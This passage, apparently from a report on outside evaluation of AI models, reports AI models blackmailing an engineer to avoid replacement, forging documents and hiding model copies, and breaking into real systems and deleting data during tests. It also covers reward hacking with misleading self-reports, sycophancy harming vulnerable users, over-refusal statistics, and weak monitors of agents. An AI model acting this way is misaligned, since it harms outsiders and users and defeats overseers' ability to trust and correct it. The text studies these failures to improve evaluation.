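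The promise to act on testers' judgement is the most useful of these because it gives the next uneasy tester a rule to cite. But OpenAI still decides when unease is serious enough to act on, and outsiders cannot see how often it has applied the rule.

Restoring the earlier version did not solve the whole problem. In March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from users, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the start of a New York Times investigation. The users said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. These emails were among the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some people, but they read like praise, and a satisfaction survey would probably have counted the senders among ChatGPT's happiest users.

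### Harmful compliance in letters about medicines

The early GPT-4 that Nathan Labenz tested would help with openly violent requests. Harmful compliance can also start with a user's innocent mistake. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao et al., 2025), a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Tylenol and acetaminophen, for instance, are the same painkiller, so one cannot be safer than the other.

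The researchers chose 50 drugs with names ranging from very common to rare. For each drug, they asked five language models to write a persuasive letter saying that it had new side effects under one of its names and that people should take it under the other. Earlier work had shown that all five models could match the names almost perfectly, so a model that used this knowledge would have refused the request.

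GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, wrote it for 47. The larger Llama3-70B did best but rejected only 21 requests.

Chen and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt. One told the model that it was allowed to refuse, and the other told it to recall how the two names were related before answering. The table shows how many of the 50 requests each model rejected:

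| Model | Original prompt | Both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 | 46 |

Llama3-8B also refused far more often with both additions, but it usually didn't explain what was wrong with the request. The remedy is limited in practice because whoever writes the prompt has to foresee which fact the model will need.

The researchers also trained the two smallest models on 300 examples of good refusals, then tested them on requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. GPT-4o-mini went from rejecting 12 of 100 illogical requests to rejecting all 100, and gave the correct reason for 79 of them. Llama3-8B went from rejecting 30 to rejecting 99.

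After this training, the models also refused some legitimate requests. Of the 20 that the researchers tried, including some based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama3-8B only 12. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests, because the models explained each refusal sensibly, but a user who needed a recall notice would still not have one. The models' scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed, so a client who looked only at those would have missed both the original fault and the side effect of the repair.

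The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to the models people use now. The design is still valuable because it separates what a model can recall from how it uses that knowledge. An evaluator who reports only that a medical chatbot passes a pharmacology exam has not shown that it will contradict a mistaken patient.

Chen and colleagues call the behaviour sycophancy because the models went along with a belief they knew enough to correct. The label fits when the user is a confused patient, but not when the user knows that the two drugs are identical and wants a misleading letter to send to others. In both cases the model complies with a harmful request, but better explanations would help only the patient.

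### Sycophancy towards vulnerable users

Assistants other than GPT-4o have also been sycophantic. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* recounts that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four tasks and concluded that it probably comes from how developers train them. Developers tune models on human ratings, and people tend to reward answers they like.

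The same article explains why agreement can hurt a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Such a patient might ask whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A clinician would try to arrange experiences that disprove the fear. A sycophantic chatbot may list unlikely ways infection could occur and add reassurance, which treats the fear as reasonable and strengthens it. The patient might well rate that answer as kind and thorough.

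Agreeing with a user in crisis can be dangerous. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, confirmed his suicidal thoughts and helped him write a suicide note, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. In another case, a man became convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his conversation with ChatGPT saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, which ChatGPT did not point out to him.

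Developers have since worked on the problem but have not eliminated it. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on a sycophancy test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the AI security company Gray Swan.

### Overreach in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside evaluation company. Each test required the model to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

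In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of that test.

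Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. At first it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the test, editing the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could hurt someone.

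The company admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Evaluators can easily make the same mistake, especially when the model's explanation is convenient for the client. A careful report would say that the model described its surroundings as simulated, and whether anyone had tested this as an explanation for its behaviour.

The incidents fit the definition of overreach, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, although it does not describe them as failures of helpfulness. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where people do not ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but always after stating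 that their surroundings were simulated.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a much more mundane case of overreach in an office. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

That test belongs to a benchmark for reward hacking, which Gray Swan defines as cheating to complete ordinary tasks. An agent may tamper with the program that scores its work, for instance, or cross a boundary that it should respect. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. The results, published in December 2026, differ enormously:

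| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less and is one of the most capable models available, so a model can be good at difficult work without cheating often. The reason it cheats less is unclear from the results, because these products differ in many ways besides their training against cheating.

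A low average can also hide a bad result. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, its average would be 0.8%. That average would badly mislead a business whose work resembled the one scenario. Even a uniformly low rate adds up, as Gray Swan points out in comments quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 opportunities to cheat in a month would cheat about eight times. The rate also counts every instance equally, whether the agent skipped a check or destroyed a colleague's work.

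A low cheating rate does not mean that a model is safe in other ways. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Yet no Google model was among the seven that cheated least. A client that needs a companion chatbot for teenagers should look at sycophancy before cheating, while one that wants an agent to manage its files should look at cheating first.

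An agent's own account of its work can make cheating look like diligence. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An evaluator therefore has to check both what an agent changed and its summary of what it did.

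### Weighing a failure

An evaluator who finds one of these failures has to tell the client how serious it is, which depends only partly on the failure rate.

The severity of a failure depends largely on whether anyone can undo the damage. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but that did not help anyone who had already resigned from a job on the new version's encouragement. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and grades them by how reversible the harm was. About 79% involved no real damage or a loss that the user could recover, 17% were costly to put right, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. These percentages are rough because the complaints are unverified user reports and an AI model graded them, but the scale is still a good one for evaluators to use.

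The evaluator should also establish who is harmed. Sycophancy mostly harms the user, though the families of deluded users suffer too. Harmful compliance and overreach often harm outsiders. For example, the companies whose systems Claude entered had not agreed to take part in a test and gained nothing from it. A user who has had the risk explained can accept some of it in return for a more useful product, but cannot accept it on behalf of a stranger.

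A failure is worse if the user has no way of noticing it. A programmer finds out at once when an agent's code will not run, but a patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is acetaminophen cannot see what is wrong with a letter comparing them. Of the complaints collected, 43% concerned overeager agents and only 9% sycophancy. Many of the reports came from programmers' websites, which may explain the gap, but people also have little reason to complain about a system that agrees with them. Evaluators should look hardest for the failures that users are least likely to report.

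A rare failure can be serious when many people are exposed to it. If a chatbot harms 1 in 10,000 of its users each week, a company with 2,000 users may not see a case for more than a month. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, the same rate would have harmed 50,000 people a week.

The evaluator has to weigh all this against the harm of over-refusal. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 avoided false statements by declining up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests, which sharply limited their usefulness, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more things up. Refusals can be dangerous as well as annoying. If a child has swallowed some tablets, a chatbot that declines to discuss overdoses might delay the parent's call for help.

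### Why a satisfaction score cannot settle the question

Clients tend to answer a worrying finding with evidence that users are happy. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and all rate it 7 out of 10. After an update, 995 rate it 7.5. The other five are so impressed that they rate it 9, and on its advice they stop taking medicine they need. The average rises to 7.51. It would still have risen, to 7.46, if those five had realised what was happening and rated the chatbot zero.

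The average therefore lets small improvements for many people outweigh a disaster for a few, and it may count the disaster as a success. It also leaves out those who were harmed without using the product, such as the companies in Anthropic's tests.

A small trial may include no cases of a rare harm. If the new version harms 1 in 10,000 users and the company tries it on 5,000, there is about a 61% chance that nobody in the trial will be harmed. The company can then truthfully say that its trial found no problem. To find such a failure, evaluators have to test conversations where it is likely, for example by writing messages as someone who is becoming manic.

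Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people will not use a product they dislike, however safe it is, and falling scores can reveal over-refusal. But the scores can help a client choose only between versions that have already passed separate tests for serious harm. OpenAI accepted a similar principle when it promised to block releases over bad behaviour even if users liked the model.

### Are these failures the price of usefulness?

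A client may reply, with good reason, that an assistant useful enough to buy will sometimes fail in these ways. A model usually cannot tell who is asking or why. An answer about toxic fumes can keep a cleaner safe or help a poisoner, so any rule that denies it to poisoners will sometimes deny it to cleaners too. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is useless, but the persistence that helps it work around a broken tool may also lead it to work around a limit it should respect. Even sycophancy can be "an artefact of helpfulness taken to the extreme", according to *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, an article on the limits of training models with human feedback.

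The client could add that evaluators are biased toward caution. Clients hire them to find harm, and an evaluator who misses a dangerous answer may lose their reputation. If they report a model as too permissive and it then declines thousands of harmless questions, nobody blames them. The retrained models in the drug study refused a quarter or more of legitimate requests, which suggests this worry is reasonable.

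This argument is strongest for harmful compliance, but even there the amount of helpfulness a client must give up for safety is not fixed. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a strict filter might stop nine of them and wrongly refuse 100 harmless requests, while a lenient filter might stop five and wrongly refuse 10. A client with only these two filters faces a trade-off, but a better filter might stop nine and wrongly refuse 10, which is safer than the lenient filter and no less helpful. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy, false statements and resistance to misuse all at once. OpenAI was describing its own product, but one would expect this result if models were getting better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

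The argument is much weaker for sycophancy. The April update made GPT-4o more pleasing, and OpenAI said it had focused too much on whether users liked an answer at that moment. An assistant that praises a bad business plan helps its user less than one that finds the flaw. The developer may lose some popularity by correcting the sycophancy, a commercial cost, but the user does not lose a useful service.

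The argument is wrong about overreach, because an agent that overreaches only appears to finish the job. A team that asks for more disk space does not want another team's files deleted, and a client that asks for working software is not helped by an agent that tampers with the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate is further evidence that persistence and restraint are compatible. An agent that asks permission before deleting anything will work more slowly, but most clients would gladly accept the delay to protect files they cannot replace.

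An evaluator can settle much of this by measuring how often a repair makes the model refuse legitimate requests. After the client attempts a repair, the evaluator reruns the dangerous requests along with similar but legitimate ones and reports both results. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now does this in a public safety index. If a repair cuts dangerous answers from 20 in 100 to one and raises wrongful refusals from two in 100 to three, the client can hardly call the original failure unavoidable. If wrongful refusals rise to 40 in 100, the client has a real objection, and the evaluator should say so in the report and help look for a narrower repair.

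## Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

An evaluator can retest a repaired system only if the client provides it in time. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to examine an early version. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the people in charge of the model do not share. It saw so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version. Anthropic trained the model further and released it without any results from Apollo on the finished version.

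The public knows about Apollo's advice because Anthropic quoted it in its system card for the Claude 4 models. HireVue, by contrast, had made its auditor's conclusion sound broader than it was.

### What the early version did

Apollo tested a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. In a typical test, the model worked as an agent at an invented company, where lying or sabotage would help it reach a goal. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes how much encouragement the model received, from a stated goal with no nudge to a "strong nudge", in which Apollo added that nothing else mattered. In one test, Apollo gave the model no goal and checked whether it would deliberately answer questions badly to stop its developer from removing an ability.

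The most extreme run was set at a fictional company called AgriLife. The model forged a document that bound the company to an animal welfare policy for ten years. The document included invented approvals from a regulator and shareholders and set a $5 billion penalty for changing the policy. The model also drafted a false press release, hid copies of a model file, and wrote a program to keep restoring its policy. The program contained a mistake and would probably have failed even inside the test. Apollo saw weaker forms of this behaviour in several other runs and was surprised that a few of them had no nudge.

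In its summary in the system card, Apollo reported that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and that it sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. The summary gives no percentages, so a reader could not tell from it whether the model schemed in 10% of runs or 90%.

Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But it deceived at such high rates in situations where deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Internal deployment means letting the company's own staff use the model, for example to write code. A deceptive model could do damage this way before the company released it to customers.

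### Anthropic's explanation and repairs

Anthropic accepted most of the findings, which largely matched what its own staff had seen. It thought the main cause was that the snapshot obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt. In one simulation, Anthropic told early versions to act as a shopping assistant for illegal online markets. The models ordered fentanyl and searched at length for weapons-grade nuclear material. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so a model that was too obedient would do badly on them.

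Anthropic also questioned how much the tests revealed about ordinary use. None of the tests used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and company names such as "SocialMedia Co." looked artificial. Even so, Anthropic was concerned by the sharp increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

While investigating the obedience problem, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, made several other changes to the training, and then repeated some of its own tests. In one, the system prompt told the model to sell sham medical products through an advice app. The early snapshots had complied almost every time, but the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models did.

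To assess the scheming, Anthropic relied partly on an automated tool in which one AI model invents situations and tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Anthropic tested scenarios similar to Apollo's and concluded that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models. Another test in the system card leaves some room for doubt. In that test, Opus 4 learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. The final model tried to blackmail the engineer more often than earlier models did, and it did so in 84% of runs even when the replacement shared its values.

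Anthropic could not have settled the matter by running Apollo's tests itself, because it never received their full details, according to its pilot sabotage risk report (Anthropic, 2025). Evaluators have good reason to keep tests private, since a developer that has them may end up training on them. Anthropic had used its automated tool to write training prompts, though only a few dozen, and saw no appreciable effect on the model. If an outsider had run a private test, nobody would have needed to check for such an effect.

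### Apollo's tests of the released model

Apollo tested the released version too, and published a comparison on 19 June 2025, four weeks after the launch. It had seven tasks for each level of encouragement:

| Encouragement | Tasks with less scheming | Tasks with more scheming | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong nudge | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| No nudge or no goal | 5 | 1 | Fell by about half |

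Anthropic's claim was therefore partly right. The model schemed much less when nobody pushed it to, a condition closer to how most people use it. But even then it schemed more often than every Claude Sonnet model in Apollo's comparison, so "roughly in line" understated the difference.

The results also fit Anthropic's explanation poorly. If the early version had schemed mainly because it was too obedient, one would expect the biggest improvement where Apollo had told it that nothing mattered except its goal, but Apollo found no significant improvement there. One possible reason is that these prompts ask for something harmless, such as promoting renewable energy, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful instructions may still follow harmless ones too far. Nobody could have noticed the discrepancy without running the same tests on both versions.

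A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to get Apollo's advice against release and then not hire Apollo again for the final model. The same commenter thought companies that admit no risks at all were far worse. Both points seem fair. Anthropic never released the snapshot Apollo had warned about, so it did not ignore the advice. But for the final model, it relied on its own estimate of the problem Apollo had raised instead of an outside measurement.

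### Should an evaluator recommend a decision?

Some evaluators think they should report what they observed and leave the decision to the client. Apollo also advised against releasing the early version of Claude Opus 4, and a month later it was still unsure whether that advice had been right or too cautious.

The first argument for making a recommendation is that evaluators understand the results better than their clients do. Apollo's staff had looked through large numbers of runs, while a manager who reads that a model "engages in strategic deception" may not know whether this is a curiosity or an emergency. The manager can learn from a recommendation how seriously the evaluator takes the result. A recommendation is also harder to ignore than a list of observations, because the client has to follow it or explain why not. Anthropic, for example, printed Apollo's advice in the system card,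 then explained the snapshot's behaviour and why it thought the final model was better.

Against this, the client knows the whole system. Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot, which safety level it had assigned, or what safeguards it would add. Some of those safeguards mattered a great deal for internal use. In the first week that Anthropic's staff used Opus 4 for programming, an older model reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 runs, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. An outsider who has never heard of this monitoring cannot say how dangerous internal use would be. (Nor was the monitoring especially strong. In an early trial the older model caught only half of a set of staged attacks. It is also unclear whether the staff were using the version Apollo had warned about.)

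The client is also responsible for the consequences, whether a release hurts people or a delay drives away customers. An evaluator who advises delay loses little if the advice is wrong. The evidence may also be too weak to support any advice. Apollo itself wrote that it finds it hard to make clear real-world recommendations from tests like these.

These objections are good reasons to limit a recommendation, but not to withhold one. An evaluator that would be alarmed to see a model released should say so, because a client that reads only the numbers may assume the evaluator is content. It should also state which version it tested, what it was not told, and what would change its mind. Apollo named the version in its advice but left out the other two. Fortune (2025) correctly reported that the advice concerned an early version, but Apollo found that people sometimes misunderstood it anyway.

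Apollo later published the wording it wished it had used. It would have recommended finding out where the scheming came from, especially in the runs without a nudge, and doing more safety training before any deployment. This is clearly better advice, because a client can carry out those steps and an outsider can check whether it did. But Apollo also included a prediction that "everyday users are likely to experience forms of deception", which goes beyond its evidence, since it admits in the same article that its tests are hard to extrapolate to real use. An evaluator can give cautious advice without predicting more than its evidence supports.

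### Findings and comparisons without advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported its findings on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, without making a recommendation. It spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot of the model would sabotage AI safety research. In the summary printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the institute reported that it found no sabotage and that the model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for its predecessor. It also listed the limits of its tests. Findings without a recommendation are the easiest verdict to defend, but they leave the client to tell the public what they mean. Anthropic wrote that these findings largely corroborated its own analysis.

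Apollo now often compares a new model with existing ones. In July 2026, for example, it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Evaluators can make such a comparison with little knowledge of the client's safeguards, but risk can rise gradually without being flagged. If each new model is 20% more dangerous than the last, and nobody counts 20% as substantial, the fifth will be about two and a half times as dangerous as the original model.

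### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A third kind of verdict is a published review of the developer's own argument. In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and a successor, Opus 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to assess the report. METR received far more than Apollo had: an unredacted draft, an internal critique, written answers to questions and conversations with staff. Anthropic also gave METR Apollo's private report.

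METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses, for each of Anthropic's main claims, whether Anthropic presented enough information, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but only "mostly" with two of the three claims supporting it. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so people monitoring its written reasoning would miss it. METR also checked the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and found their removal justified.

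Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential information before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone as a result. But METR's review did change Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and the published version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved the report, but readers of the final review cannot see how strong the original argument was. In 2026 METR addressed this by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports and telling readers to rely on the first.

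The 2026 reviews were also more critical. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but called several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

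Reviews like these take time. METR published its first one five months after Anthropic released Opus 4. The March review came five weeks after the release of Opus 4.6, and METR admitted that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. Apollo gave its advice early enough to affect the release of Opus 4, but it knew much less than METR did later.

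A client may also choose not to have a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. It had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### The four opinions in accounting

Financial auditors choose one of four opinions with standard wording on a company's financial statements, and investors know what each one means. The examples below apply these opinions to a fictional developer that claims its safeguards stop a chatbot from helping people make weapons.

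| Opinion | Meaning in accounting | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The statements are fair in every way that matters | "We tested the safeguards and agree with the developer's claim." |
| Qualified | The statements are fair except for a specific problem | "We agree for written requests, but the safeguards often fail when the user uploads a photograph." |
| Adverse | The statements are misleading as a whole | "We disagree with the claim, because the safeguards failed in most of our tests of every kind." |
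| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion | "We had the model for two days and it recognised our tests, so we cannot say whether the claim is true." |

Apollo gave something very close to a disclaimer for Opus 4.6. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no severe misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often remarked that someone was testing it. Better tests would have taken too long to build, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. It also co-wrote a statement for the system card that its work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. Without that statement, Anthropic could truthfully have written that Apollo had tested the model and found nothing seriously wrong.

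METR's May review is closest to a qualified opinion, though the match is poor. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests, so publishing only the word "agree" would have hidden a serious criticism. An AI evaluator in that position needs to give two opinions, one on whether the conclusion is true and another on whether the client has shown it.

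Standard wording would also prevent smaller confusions. In the summary of its 2025 review, METR "agrees" with Anthropic that the risk is "low", but Anthropic had called it "very low but not negligible". Further on, METR calls the risk from internal use "very low". METR probably did not mean to disagree with Anthropic, but a reader cannot be sure.

Apollo's advice on the early Opus 4 does not fit in the table. A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company has described itself fairly, not on whether anyone should buy its shares. AI evaluators could likewise give their opinion on the developer's claims first and put any advice about release under a separate heading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include staff of Apollo and METR, proposes a standard audit report with room for both, covering the scope, the level of assurance,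 the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations.

### When the evaluator has not tested the repair

An evaluator that reports a serious failure should find out what the client did about it. If the evaluator has tested the repair, it can report the result as its own finding. If not, it should report the repair as the client's claim. For Opus 4, two sentences under Apollo's advice would have been enough: "Anthropic reports that further training has largely corrected this behaviour. Apollo has not tested the corrected version." Anthropic came close to this wording one paragraph after the advice, where it disclosed that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and presented the improvement as its own belief.

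An evaluator can check a client's statement that it has fixed a problem without accusing the client of lying. METR asked Anthropic whether it had put any training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning, since a model that loses points for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was an honest mistake, but it would have gone uncorrected if METR had accepted it without checking. METR also disclosed what it could not check, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. It had interviewed only one employee about the company's answers.

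Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion should state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. By that rule, Apollo's advice lapsed once Anthropic had retrained the model. That did not mean Apollo had approved the retrained model, and no outsider published anything to replace its advice until June. The UK AI Security Institute handled this better with Opus 4.6. It had also tested an early snapshot, but it later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

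The contract should reserve time for a second test, ideally a few days between delivery of the repaired version and its release. It should also let the evaluator publish results from before and after the repair. Apollo could test the released Opus 4, but it published its comparison of the two versions with Anthropic's permission. If the client refuses a second test, the evaluator can still test the product after release and publish the results, although people will already be using it.

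## METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research inside OpenAI

Apollo needed Anthropic's permission to publish its comparison of the two versions of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI also controls what evaluators may publish about its unreleased models, and in 2026 it agreed to different terms with different outside groups. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents and tested the system that monitors such agents. In November, Apollo agreed to spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models secretly work against the company's intentions.

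In all three engagements, OpenAI showed outsiders material that few people beyond its staff had seen. The agreements they had signed determined how much of it they could make public.

### OpenAI's permission clause

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators who test models before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but they need advance written permission to disclose confidential information, and OpenAI must first review the text and approve it in writing. OpenAI says it checks the text for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

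Under the contracts, confidential information includes the evaluator's own work, the terms of the agreement, and nearly everything the evaluator learns about OpenAI on the job. A model's outputs are confidential if OpenAI has not released that model by the proposed publication date, and the rule applies separately to each snapshot. OpenAI may never release an early snapshot, so results from that snapshot can stay confidential long after the finished model goes on sale. If Apollo had tested the early Opus 4 snapshot under these terms, it would have needed written permission to tell anyone that it had advised against release.

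An evaluator would also struggle to tell the public that OpenAI had refused permission to publish a finding, because the finding and the clause that blocks its publication are both confidential. Outsiders would see no report and could not tell whether the evaluator had found nothing or had found something OpenAI wanted to hide.

In one excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, though trade secrets stay protected, and researchers can publish non-commercial work based on publicly available models. They can also disclose what a law or court requires. None of the excerpts lets an evaluator voluntarily warn an authority about a danger, which the international accountancy rules allow accountants to do.

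OpenAI has good reasons to read a report before publication. An evaluator might accidentally reveal a trade secret, explain how to defeat a safeguard, or get a fact wrong. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo and the testing company Irregular that appeared after its review. But the list doesn't show how many others OpenAI blocked, or what the evaluators left out to get approval. A company can also check for errors and secrets without having a veto, as Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics showed.

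### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit faults in software. It meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to examine what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored their work.

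The researchers had seven questions to answer, including the order of events and why agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later one that targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded the company's own investigation and planned repairs, so the public got an outside account of what the agents did without an outside opinion on how well OpenAI had responded.

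OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on the researchers' work. The researchers did not see it before publication, and their scope did not include checking its claims. They disclosed both facts. Without that disclosure, a reader who knew that METR had taken part could easily have assumed that it endorsed OpenAI's version.

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report to the company, the researchers raised questions about how it had put the data together. In response, OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and they obtained better evidence on that visit. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, which led OpenAI to supply a more comprehensive set of transcripts for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August.

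On the third visit, the researchers also corrected an embarrassing error that would probably have appeared in a report written after two days. They had thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the activity.

Six days was not enough time to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers took no fee from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run its models.

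### What OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, adding angle brackets where they were unsure what the original meant. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name, which the researchers replaced with "[big]".

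The limit on quotation matters because much of the report is about why the agents acted as they did. An agent that writes "this is forbidden" shows more awareness than one that writes "this might not be allowed", and a paraphrase can hide that difference. The brackets at least show readers when they are relying on the researchers' interpretation.

Under the agreement, the researchers and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. If they could not agree on how to describe an important one, the researchers could still use a summary statement on the first page to disclose that it existed. The researchers stated that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

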